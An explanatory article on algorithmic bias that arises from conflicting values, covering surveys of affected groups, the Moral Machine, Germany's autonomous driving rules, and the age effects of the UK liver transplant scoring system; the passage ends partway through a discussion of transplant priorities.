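# Algorithmic bias from conflicting values, and how to find and reduce disadvantage to groups

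## What bias means and where values enter an automated decision

Algorithmic bias is a systematic deviation in a computer system's output from some standard of how the system ought to perform. People mostly use the term when software helps to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place, and the members of one group fare worse than everybody else. Many such cases result from bad data, and others from disagreement about what the system should achieve or what fair treatment is. The disagreement is a value conflict if no possible design would satisfy everyone involved. Somebody has to decide how to resolve it before the software can run, and that decision can produce group disadvantage, which is a systematically worse outcome or error rate for people who share a characteristic such as sex, age, ethnicity or nationality.

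### When software makes the decision

An automated decision system is software whose output decides, or strongly influences, how an organisation treats a person. The system is autonomous if a human doesn't have to approve each decision, as when software rejects online credit applications within seconds. Software that shows a score to a loan officer is not autonomous, as long as the officer judges the application rather than automatically following the score.

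That proviso is a legal test in Britain. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as amended in 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if "there is no meaningful human ..." in taking it. Those provisions cover law enforcement, but the UK GDPR, the general data protection law, has the same wording. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the test in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) requires the reviewer to look at the case before the decision takes effect, understand the system's logic and limits, and have the authority to change the result. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Human involvement in designing the system does not count either.

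Many organisations may be making solely automated decisions without knowing it. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence from over 30 employers up to January 2026 and concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably doing this, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. The employers volunteered, so the sample can't show how common the practice is. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets automated decisions even more broadly. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score is already an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) attributes this ruling to the fact that a low SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

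Autonomy matters for bias because it removes the person who might have noticed it. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, warn that an autonomous system can do significant harm that nobody corrects until it is too late. Keeping a human in the process doesn't guarantee an unbiased decision either, because an unbiased algorithm may support a biased human, and both may be biased at once, as Fazelpour and Danks (2021) point out in *Algorithmic bias*.

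### Bias as deviation from a standard

Danks and London use "bias" in an old, neutral sense to mean deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical (the true value in a population), moral, legal or another kind, and the same thing can deviate from one standard while meeting another. For example, in the US figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists, so both professions are statistically biased relative to the population. Whether either is morally biased depends on how the numbers came about and on what distribution of jobs would be right, and statistics cannot determine the right distribution.

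A builder may therefore want a statistical bias. Suppose a health service trains an algorithm to allocate care using records of past decisions that were unjust. A model that accurately reproduced those decisions would continue the injustice. Danks and London suggest that the builder might instead train it on data showing how care ought to be distributed. The model would then be statistically biased but, if the builder's view of justice is right, morally unbiased.

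Not everyone accepts the neutral usage of "bias". In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum reserved the word for discrimination that is both systematic and unfair. They sorted bias in computer systems into three categories: preexisting bias, which comes from social institutions and attitudes; technical bias, which comes from technical constraints; and emergent bias, which arises in use. The philosopher Thomas Kelly also holds that bias is always bad. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, describes Kelly's view as defining bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Johnson herself defends a neutral view, in which a bias is whatever guides an inference when the evidence leaves several conclusions open. On this view, anything that learns from examples must have biases.

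*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a case in which a bank's algorithm approves fewer loans for an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but the minority scores lower on these because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. Someone who cares only about predicting repayment accurately will call the algorithm unbiased, while someone who thinks a lender should not deepen an unjust inequality will call it biased. The paper argues that a public accusation of bias is a moral demand, and that nobody may press such a demand on others who can reasonably reject the theory of justice behind it. The least demanding reasonable theory then prevails. But this outcome also favors some values over others, and in the bank's case it leaves the minority at a disadvantage.

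The neutral sense of bias is more useful for value conflicts. On Kelly's account, people must agree on which norm is genuine before they can agree that a system is biased, and in a value conflict they disagree about the norm. Bias here therefore means systematic deviation from a stated standard, and a claim of bias is incomplete unless it names the standard.

### Five sources of bias

Danks and London distinguish five places where a deviation can come from.

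- Training data bias comes from the examples. A self-driving car that has learned only in Pittsburgh will have picked up Pittsburgh's driving customs, which is a defect if the maker means to sell it across the United States.
- Algorithmic focus bias comes from which information the system uses or ignores. A model that takes in a characteristic the law forbids for that decision is legally biased, even if its predictions are statistically sound.
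- Algorithmic processing bias comes from the computation itself, often on purpose. Engineers might add a module to an autonomous weapon that blocks firing near a protected historical site, and so push its decisions away from what the unmodified algorithm would have produced.
- Transfer context bias appears when people use a system outside the setting it was meant for, such as an American self-driving car on British roads.
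- Interpretation bias appears when the user, or another piece of software, misreads the output. A "surveillance value" might express how uncertain a person's identity is, or how probable it is that the person is doing something wrong, and a system that confuses the two will watch the wrong people.

The boundaries between sources of bias are not sharp. If the Pittsburgh car had been meant for worldwide use, its trouble in Britain would count as training data bias. The classification still helps builders fix bias, because they can sometimes offset a bias from one source with a deliberate bias elsewhere, such as a computation that corrects for a known skew in the data.

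### When removing one bias creates another

Sometimes no repair satisfies every standard. This can happen when a variable is informative but also sensitive, meaning that there are moral or legal reasons not to use it. Using the variable violates the moral or legal standard, but leaving it out makes the predictions deviate from the statistical standard. Danks and London conclude that it is then unclear what "unbiased" would mean.

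The difficulty grows when the sensitive variable is a proxy, meaning that it stands in for another variable, as a postcode can for ethnicity. Danks and London imagine a trait T that affects job performance and that an employer may properly consider, but that is hard to observe. Gender correlates with T, and they leave open whether the employer may use gender instead. In an invented example where 60% of men and 40% of women have T, a score that uses gender will rank every man above an otherwise identical woman, so the 40% of women who have T will rank below otherwise identical men who lack it. A score without gender will rank such men and women equally, but on average it will rate women too high and men too low.

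Deleting the sensitive variable does not reliably remove its influence. Fazelpour and Danks note that other variables usually encode it. A lender that drops race but keeps US zip codes, for example, still has much of the information about race.

### Three routes from value conflict to group disadvantage

In politics, people with different values can often support the same policy. Fazelpour and Danks argue that algorithms offer much less room for this, because a learning system must optimise one precise quantity, and different values almost always imply different quantities. Even small disagreements therefore lead to different models. This can disadvantage a group in three main ways.

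When people's values conflict, the builder of a system may adopt one side's standard and leave the other side at a disadvantage. Some people think a self-driving car should minimise casualties wherever they occur, while others think it may give its passengers extra weight. The Moral Machine survey collected views on this dispute from people around the world. Whichever rule the manufacturer picks, somebody will consider the car biased. If the manufacturer favours passengers, and pedestrians in a given city are more often old or poor than passengers are, the risk falls on the old and the poor. Danks and London suggest that favouring passengers might be the only way to get people to trust the cars, and that if the cars greatly reduce road deaths, accepting that bias could be right all things considered.

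The builder may also average many views, so that the smaller group's view disappears. Imagine that 1,000 people judge whether a phrase is abusive. For 900 of them it is an insult, but for the other 100, who belong to one community, it is a friendly greeting. A filter that follows the majority label, "abusive", matches 90% of the judgments but deletes that community's greetings. Abeba Birhane, in her entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a related effect in ordinary training. When a procedure treats all errors equally, or engineers tune a model for overall accuracy, the model may fit the majority in a way that disadvantages the minority. Her concern is with under-represented groups in general. The problem is worse when people disagree over the right answer, because overall accuracy is then measured as if the majority's answer were the truth.

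An organisation may also take a system that reflects one population's norms and use it on another. Danks and London consider moving a healthcare algorithm from a research hospital to a rural clinic. If its rules for allocating care assume the hospital's resources, it will make morally flawed decisions at the clinic. A similar problem has occurred with text. Engineers often clean training data with blocklists of offensive words, which apply a general rule about obscenity to communities with their own norms. Birhane reports that this filtering has removed a disproportionate amount of text from and about minorities, including language that LGBTQI+ communities use to discuss sexual health.

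Bias from conflicting values differs from plain error, where nobody disputes the standard. If a car's camera fails to detect pedestrians at dusk, people who would put passengers first and people who would count all lives equally want the same repair. Plain error can still disadvantage a group, even though no one defends the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that commercial face recognition worked less well on women and on darker faces, and worst on dark-skinned women.

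A practical test is to ask whether people who disagree about values would all call the output wrong. The test is harder to apply to arrest records, which builders of crime prediction tools use as a proxy for offending. Where police patrol some groups more heavily, the gap between arrests and offences is probably larger for those groups. Everyone might agree that true offending would be the better measure, but whether to use arrests in the meantime is a question of values.

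### Counting the errors

The basic tool for measuring how much worse one group fares is the confusion matrix, a table that compares a system's outputs with what actually happened. Suppose a university's system flags students who are likely to drop out, and the university ignores the flags for a year to see how accurate they are. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Flagged, dropped out (true positives) | Flagged, stayed (false positives) | Not flagged, dropped out (false negatives) | Not flagged, stayed (true negatives) |
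|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (1,000 students) | 120 | 80 | 80 | 720 |
| Group B (1,000 students) | 270 | 180 | 130 | 420 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, which is 20% in group A (200 of 1,000) and 40% in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome, here the students who stayed, whom the system wrongly flags. It is 10% in group A (80 of 800) and 30% in group B (180 of 600). The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, which is 40% in both groups (80 of 200 and 180 of 450). The false positive share is the share of the whole group that the system wrongly flags, which is 8% in group A and 18% in group B. The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses, which is 40% in group A and 32.5% in group B.

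The denominator behind each of these names is worth checking, since usage varies even in good reference works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, defines the false positive rate with the denominator that belongs to the false discovery rate. The difference matters. The university can use the false discovery rate to argue that a flag means the same thing in both groups. A student in group B who was never going to leave can reply that the system was three times as likely to flag her as a similar student in group A. Both are right about the table, and when base rates differ, no imperfect system can equalise all of these rates.

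Which group is worse off also depends on how the university uses the flags, even when the software is the same. If the university refuses places to applicants like those it flags, the harm falls on those flagged wrongly, and group B has more of them. If it offers flagged students extra tuition, the students it fails to flag lose out, and group A has the higher miss rate.

### The builder's decisions, in order

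Fazelpour and Danks find value judgements at every stage of the work, from specifying the problem through data and modelling to deployment. The decisions come in roughly that order, and each limits the options for later ones. Fazelpour and Danks also observe that developers often pass the choices about errors back to whoever commissioned the system.

1. Whether to automate the decision at all, whom it will affect, and what those people want from it. A university's staff and students may care about overall retention, about the students least likely to succeed, or about repairing past injustice.
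2. What the system should predict or maximise. "Student success" could mean grades, graduation or later salary. Even the choice between first-year and second-year grades can matter, if minority students face extra difficulties in their first year.
3. Which past cases to learn from and whose judgements to accept as labels, the recorded answers from which the system learns. Admissions records, for example, cannot show how the applicants whom the university rejected would have done.
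4. What to do when the people who supply the judgements disagree.
5. Which variables the system may use, including proxies for sensitive ones.
6. Which errors matter most, and which rates should be equal across groups.
7. What happens to a person whom the system flags, who can overrule it, and in which places and for how long the organisation may use it before somebody checks it again.

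## Finding out which groups hold which values

Before choosing a system's goals, its builder needs to know what the people it affects want and where they disagree. Finding this out takes four steps.

1. List everyone the system affects, including people who will never use it. For a welfare system this means current and future claimants, caseworkers and taxpayers. For a self-driving car it means pedestrians as well as passengers.
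2. Ask these people open questions about what they want, then ask them to choose between concrete trade-offs with amounts attached, such as three weeks' less waiting against 10% more wrongful rejections.
3. Report each group's answers separately, because an average can hide a minority's view.
4. Decide who has the authority to settle whatever remains in dispute, and which settlements the law rules out.

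### Open questions first

A survey with fixed options can only pick up values its designers have already thought of. To see what people raise unprompted, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 free-text descriptions of how an AI language model should behave, written by English-speaking online workers in 75 countries (*What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, 2026). Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and fewer than a quarter of respondents asked for any other single value.

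People who wanted truth disagreed about what it is. Some wanted the consensus of experts, others wanted to hear every side and judge for themselves, and a few wanted facts that are unpopular or politically incorrect. A yes-or-no question about truthfulness would have missed these differences. People also disagreed about whether they wanted other features. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what a model will discuss, 65% were in favour and 23% against, and some opponents called guardrails censorship.

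These percentages are rough. The answers averaged 40 words, so a person who left out a value may still care about it. Two researchers who sorted the same sample of answers into categories also agreed only moderately. A bank can't infer what its loan applicants want from people's wishes about chatbots, so it would have to ask the applicants its own open questions.

### Trade-offs with amounts

The builder next has to find out how much of one value people would give up for another. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 people in the United States to make such choices. Each person considered one decision, about a prison sentence, a job application, a mortgage or a medical insurance premium. The answers depended heavily on the decision. For job applications, 75.8% found a human decision acceptable and 44.3% an automated one, while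 for insurance the figures were almost equal, at 49% and 48%. When fairness competed with the privacy of the people in the training data, most respondents put fairness first for prison sentences and hiring, but privacy first for mortgages and insurance.

When respondents had to choose between fairness and accuracy, most chose accuracy in every scenario, from 68% for hiring to 80% for prison. This doesn't justify a company running an accurate but biased system, because the question was too vague. Its options used words instead of amounts. A system could favour one group "strongly", "moderately" or "slightly", and the only option without any bias came with a "highly incorrect" result. The example of a favoured group was brunettes, so the answers reveal little about how people would judge bias against an ethnic minority. Respondents also tended to regard an unfair result as an inaccurate one,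 so many of them may not have seen fairness and accuracy as separate. It would be clearer to state, for each option, how many out of 1,000 qualified applicants from each group the system would wrongly reject.

People's answers also depend on whether they are asked what would be right, what they would accept for themselves or what they would want the law to require. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues found that people thought a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, even when they imagined being in the car with their own child. Yet *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) recounts that respondents preferred not to travel in such a car and opposed laws requiring this behaviour. A builder should therefore ask the three questions separately.

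### Welfare claimants and everyone else

Research on welfare provides the clearest evidence for reporting answers by group. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports three online surveys of 3,249 people in the US and the UK. In two of them, respondents rated whether they would rather have a public servant or an AI program handle a benefit application, from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The AI was usually faster but wrongly rejected more applications. About half the respondents answered for themselves. In the other half, claimants answered as they thought non-claimants would, and non-claimants as they thought claimants would. In the UK, they earned a small bonus for each accurate prediction.

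| | US survey | UK survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| Time the AI would save | 1 to 6 weeks out of 8 | 0 to 3 weeks out of 4 |
| Additional wrongful rejections | 5% to 30% | 0% to 20% |
| Accuracy loss that respondents would accept, on average, per week saved | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How far claimants' willingness to use AI was below non-claimants' | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
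| Non-claimants' overestimate of claimants' willingness | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Claimants' underestimate of non-claimants' willingness | 4.8 points | 0.9 points (not statistically significant) |

A gap of nearly 6 points out of 100 is modest. Individual answers to one of the UK questions had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, so answers must have varied far more within each group than between the groups. But claimants were, on average, more reluctant in all 56 combinations of speed and error that the two surveys covered.

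The overall average hides most of the difference between claimants and non-claimants. Claimants made up 21% of the Americans who answered for themselves, so the average of all answers was about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'. A government that set its system by the overall average would mostly be following people who don't depend on that system. In *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a Max Planck Society press release about the study, lead author Mengchen Dong calls it a "dangerous assumption" that average opinion represents everybody with a stake.

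Non-claimants were also poor at guessing what claimants wanted. In the US, they overestimated claimants' willingness by slightly more than the gap between the two groups, as if they assumed claimants felt the same way they did. In the UK, even with money at stake, they allowed for only about a quarter of the gap. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they had claimed other benefits in the past or knew a claimant. Builders therefore can't rely on sympathetic outsiders to represent claimants and have to ask claimants directly, as Amsterdam did when it consulted residents about its welfare screening model.

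The third survey may help explain why claimants are more reluctant. In it, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. As a baseline, they were told that public servants take 40 working days and wrongly reject 30% of applications, so "10% more" wrongful rejections meant 33%. Halving the wait made non-claimants 19 percentage points more likely to choose a program, but claimants only 11 points. The groups differed less over errors, as raising wrongful rejections by half made non-claimants 64 points less likely to choose a program and claimants 58 points less likely. Claimants therefore cared less about speed than non-claimants did, but didn't object more strongly to mistakes, so offering faster decisions would probably do less to win them over. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may have other priorities that non-claimants fail to recognise.

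The UK researchers told some respondents that claimants could appeal to a public servant. Those respondents believed it, but their preferences barely changed. The estimated effect was 0.03, compared with 0.44 for accuracy losses, and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The Max Planck Society describes the effect as a slight increase in trust. The survey measured reactions to a hypothetical appeal, so it can't show how much a real one helps someone the system has wrongly rejected.

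All the respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Claimants who struggle to get online are probably under-represented, and they may have the most trouble with an automated service.

Bosri and colleagues also compared respondents by gender, minority status and work in machine learning in each of four scenarios, with weaker results. Minority respondents were less accepting of automated prison sentencing than other respondents (p = 0.045), but the researchers found no such difference for jobs, mortgages or insurance. With so many comparisons, this borderline result may be due to chance.

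### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, the survey on self-driving cars, gathered far more answers than any of these studies. In Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), *The Moral Machine experiment*, the data consist of 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw a car that could not avoid killing someone and chose who should survive. The scenarios varied nine factors:

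- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- pedestrians or passengers
- women or men
- people crossing legally or illegally
- fit or less fit people
- higher or lower social status
- swerving or staying on course

The website combined these factors at random, so the researchers could isolate the effect of each. For age, they took the probability that respondents spared young characters and subtracted the probability that they spared old ones, averaging over all the other factors. The result was 0.49, where 0 would mean that age made no difference and 1 would mean that the young always survived. If each dilemma about age sets a younger group against an older one, and only one group survives, people spared the younger group about three times in four. Only the preferences for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong.

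Nearly 493,000 respondents also gave their age, gender, education, income, and political and religious views. These characteristics changed the strength of the preferences by less than 0.1 and never changed their direction. For example, men's preference for sparing female characters was 0.06 weaker than women's, but men still spared female characters more often than male ones. Older and younger respondents both preferred to spare the young.

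Many people still disagreed with the majority, since roughly a quarter of the choices about age favored the older characters. These people weren't concentrated in one demographic group, so a builder who reports only group averages will miss their disagreement. The builder should also report how widely opinions vary within each group.

Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, described each by its nine effect sizes, and grouped countries with similar profiles. Three clusters emerged:

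- A Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young was much weaker than elsewhere.
- A Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. It had a stronger preference for sparing the young, and also favoured women and fit people more.

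Some of these differences follow existing inequalities. In countries with a wider gap between rich and poor, respondents were more inclined to spare high-status people over low-status people. A car that learned its priorities from respondents in such a country would put poor people at greater risk in a place where they are already worse off.

### From a popular preference to a rule

Critics have questioned whether anyone should program a car from these answers. One problem is that the respondents selected themselves. Awad and colleagues accept that their sample may not represent any country's population, and say that policymakers should not treat it as the final word. They defend the sample by pointing out that its results match cultural differences known from other research. For instance, the more a country's culture differed from that of the US in the World Values Survey, the more its Moral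 Machine answers differed from US answers (a correlation of 0.49). This is good evidence that the answers aren't random, but it doesn't show what people who never visited the website think. Those people probably include many older people, who would lose most from a rule that favours the young.

Another criticism is that such dilemmas hardly ever happen. Awad and colleagues reply that society needs a rule in advance however rare they are, and that cars distribute risk between people even in ordinary traffic. The second reply is better, but the survey did not measure how people want that risk distributed. Every character was certain to live or die, and the car always identified each one correctly, for example as a child or an executive. The results therefore offer little help to an engineer who has to decide how much room a car should leave a cyclist and how much it may delay the passenger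 to do so.

The most serious objection is that popularity doesn't make a rule right. *What should AI see?* (2022) suggests that choices between, for example, athletes and homeless people reveal more about the respondents and their cultures than about how AI should behave, and that sorting people into these categories may itself violate human rights. The votes wouldn't work as a test of a machine's ethics either. According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), performance on dilemmas is the most popular way to check whether a machine behaves ethically. But if the right answers come from a vote, a high score only shows that the machine agrees with the voters.

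Turning votes into a rule can also shrink a minority's influence. In 2018 Noothigattu and colleagues proposed estimating how much weight each respondent gives to every factor and then averaging the weights. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed this proposal in a simplified model with two groups, each of which agrees internally. The minority won less than its proportional share of the disputed cases, and the shortfall grew as the two groups' weights moved further apart. If each group's weights are drawn as an arrow and the arrows are at right angles, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes. If the arrows point in nearly opposite directions, 150 degrees apart, it wins only about 13%.

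Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers must follow public opinion. They argue that a government that refuses to give children priority should be ready to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car kills a child in such a situation. It is sensible to use a survey this way, to predict how people will react to a rule, though the results can't justify the rule.

### Who settles the dispute

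A German government-appointed commission had already rejected the young-first rule when the Moral Machine results appeared. The transport minister appointed the 14-member commission in 2016, with a former constitutional court judge as chair. Its report (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017) contains 20 rules. Rule 7 puts human life before animals and property, which matches the survey. Rule 9 contradicts the survey by forbidding cars to distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable.

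The ban became law in July 2021. Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, which the US Library of Congress summarises in *Germany* (2021), requires a car's accident avoidance system to give human life the highest priority and forbids it from weighting lives by personal characteristics such as age or sex. The commission could only recommend this rule, but the Act binds manufacturers. It therefore protects older people in Germany against the preference for sparing younger people that most Moral Machine respondents share.

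The law only partly settles another dispute, over whether a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The law firm CMS notes in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* that the Act does not explicitly prohibit counting lives.

The commission also shows how hard it is to include everyone affected. Its members came from law, philosophy, engineering and the church, and included executives of Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of Germany's largest motoring club and the head of the national consumer federation. Nobody on the list of members represented an organisation of pedestrians, older people or disabled people. The commission protected these groups anyway, but a body that leaves out the people at risk won't always do so.

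### Letting people build the rule

The people affected by a system can also help write its rules. 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from shops and caterers, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Staff used to choose the recipients by hand, often by convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Over a year, university researchers worked with staff, donors, recipient organisations and volunteers to build an algorithm to choose recipients, using a method called WeBuildAI. The main conflict was between equity (sending food where the need was greatest) and efficiency (keeping drives short).

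Each of the 23 participants repeatedly chose between two imaginary recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, the time since their last donation and other factors. Software then fitted a model to each person's choices. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule, and ten of them decided that the fitted model represented them better. When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients and awards points by rank. The algorithm adds up the points and shows the top twelve recipients to a staff member, who makes the final decision.

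The two ways of asking could give different answers. One staff member's choices between recipients put travel time first, while her written rule favoured poor areas. She kept the model based on her choices because she thought it was closer to what mattered in practice. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but they found that some volunteers gave recipients' needs just as much weight. Non-claimants similarly misjudged what welfare claimants cared about.

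The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation receives them all. The index fell from 68 under the staff's decisions to 42 under the algorithm. The median poverty rate in the areas receiving food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median driving distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. These results come from a simulation, so they don't show how staff would have used the recommendations or whether volunteers would have accepted the trips.

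The method also left out the people who eat the food, so employees of the recipient organisations had to speak for them. All but one of the participants were white, and eight of the 23 took part only in the early sessions. Nearly all participants wanted some groups' votes to count for more than others'. On average they gave 46% of the voting power to 412 Food Rescue's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. 412 Food Rescue, which ran the service, thus had almost twice as much say as the organisations that relied on it. One volunteer trusted 412 Food Rescue less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, although she still considered the algorithm fair.

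Feffer and colleagues point out that adding up ranks doesn't necessarily stop people from misreporting their preferences to get their way. Misreporting was less of a danger here, because nobody could easily predict how a false answer would affect future donations. The participants also all wanted food to go to people in need without wasting the drivers' time, and disagreed mainly about how to balance these aims. The method has not yet been shown to work among people who reject each other's aims, as they might if the question were whether to screen welfare claimants for fraud at all.

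## Choosing what the system should predict or maximise

Once a builder knows what people want from a system, someone has to choose its target, the quantity it will predict or maximise. This choice settles a value conflict before anyone collects data. Suppose the staff of a hospital agree that a program should find the patients with the greatest need. Some mean the patients closest to death, others those in most pain, and others those whom treatment would help most. The program has to put patients in a single order, so someone must choose one meaning or decide how much weight each gets. Patients who would have come first under a different meaning then rank lower.

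Better data and modelling can't fix a badly chosen target, because they only bring predictions closer to it. If the target leaves out much of what one group needs or could gain, a perfectly accurate prediction will too. An accuracy test won't reveal the problem, because it compares predictions with that same target.

### The Transplant Benefit Score

The UK's system for offering donated livers went wrong in this way, although its developers were trying to save lives and consulted patients. The National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) began in March 2018. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs it, expected it to gain more years of life from the available livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. The scheme covers livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half the supply. If the donor died because their heart stopped, doctors at the nearest transplant centre choose the recipient.

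When a liver becomes available, an algorithm ranks compatible adults with chronic liver disease or liver cancer by their Transplant Benefit Score, and the scheme offers the liver to the person at the top. The 2021 methods paper for NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* defines the score as the difference between two predictions:

Transplant Benefit Score = predicted survival over five years with this liver − predicted survival over five years without a transplant

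Each prediction is a number of days, up to 1,826 (five years). If the models predict that a patient will live 1,500 days with the liver and 300 without it, the score is 1,200.

The UK's liver transplant scheme was supposed to maximise years of life, but its score counts only days within five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose five years because they had data only for that period. Data about life on the waiting list cover an even shorter period, because few patients are still waiting after two years. When NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models, its working group therefore used an estimated survival curve that drew on other registries, and a longer limit would have involved more guesswork.

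The limit therefore had a practical reason, but it also changed what the scheme maximises. In 2015, before the launch, a patient group warned that a five-year count would understate what younger patients stand to gain.

### What the five-year limit hides

Researchers in Edinburgh measured the effect in 2024. They took the ages and blood results of 1,808 people with chronic liver disease whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit had assessed since 2002, combined them with representative synthetic data, and modelled Transplant Benefit Scores. Older and younger patients had very different scores even though they were equally ill. Both groups had a median of 56 on the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), which estimates the severity of the disease from blood tests.

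| Median | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives 1,336 and 712. These figures only approximate the median scores, because the median of individual differences need not equal the difference between two medians.

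Three quarters of the younger patients scored 1,095 or less, while three quarters of the older ones scored 1,116 or more. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with disease milder than a UKELD of 49, the usual minimum for a transplant, but many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. A Birmingham liver specialist told the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh results support a weaker claim, that younger patients usually have to be much sicker.

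Almost all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant. With a transplant, patients of any age typically live through most of the five years that the score covers. Most recipients live longer than that, with a five-year survival rate of 83% for adults after a first, non-emergency transplant, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*. A transplant can add 17 to 22 years of life on average, according to NIHR Cambridge Biomedical Research Centre's *Patients better off accepting a ‘poorer quality’ liver than waiting* (2024). The score leaves out the years after the fifth, and younger patients can usually expect more of them.

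An invented example with three patients makes the effect easier to see. For simplicity, it treats their lengths of life as certain.

| Patient | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with one | Gain over a lifetime | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, aged 25 | 4 | 31 | 27 | 1 |
| B, aged 40 | 1 | 30 | 29 | 4 |
| C, aged 66 | 0.5 | 12 | 11.5 | 4.5 |

Over a lifetime, B gains the most and C the least. Within five years, C gains the most and A gains very little. The five-year ranking (C, B, A) is also the order in which the patients would die without a transplant. With a new liver, all three would live past the five-year limit, so each is counted as surviving five years, and the ranking depends only on how long they would survive without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the real score also mostly measures how urgently people need a transplant,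 although its developers had presented predicting survival after a transplant as its main advantage over the old system.

Survival figures suggest that a longer limit would mostly close the gap between younger and older adults rather than reverse it. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients with and without transplants over a longer period. The average gain was 4.9 years for people aged 18 to 29, 6.4 years at 30 to 49, 6.3 years at 50 to 69, and 3.7 years from 70 upwards. The youngest adults gained less than those in middle age because they also lived longest without a transplant. This method has a cut-off too, so it may still understate the gain for the youngest.

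### Fewer deaths, longer waits

The scheme has achieved part of its aim. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in its first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen. Some of them helped to run the scheme, but the Edinburgh researchers, who criticise it, also accept that short-term deaths on the list fell, and add that death rates became equal across age groups.

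Later results are more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that between 6% and 12% of new patients, depending on the year, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted part of the period. Narayanan and colleagues also point out that the UK replaced regional allocation with national allocation at the same time, which would have helped very ill patients in regions that had been short of livers, so it is hard to know how much of any improvement is due to the score.

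The change made younger patients wait longer. BBC News reported in *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* that they waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. Social Care Today, reporting on the same investigation, put the gap before 2018 at about 40 days. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives.

Both sides can have the facts right and still disagree about whether the outcome is fair. Someone who thinks everyone on the list should face the same risk of dying can reasonably call it fair. Someone who wants each liver to add as many years of life as possible will call it biased against the young, and can cite the scheme's stated aim in support.

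### Who should come first

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, published a guide to these disagreements in March 2025, when NHS Blood and Transplant was reviewing the scheme. The guide explains that the NHS had considered several goals, each of which would lead to a different choice of patient. These goals and the argument for favouring the young lead to three main principles.

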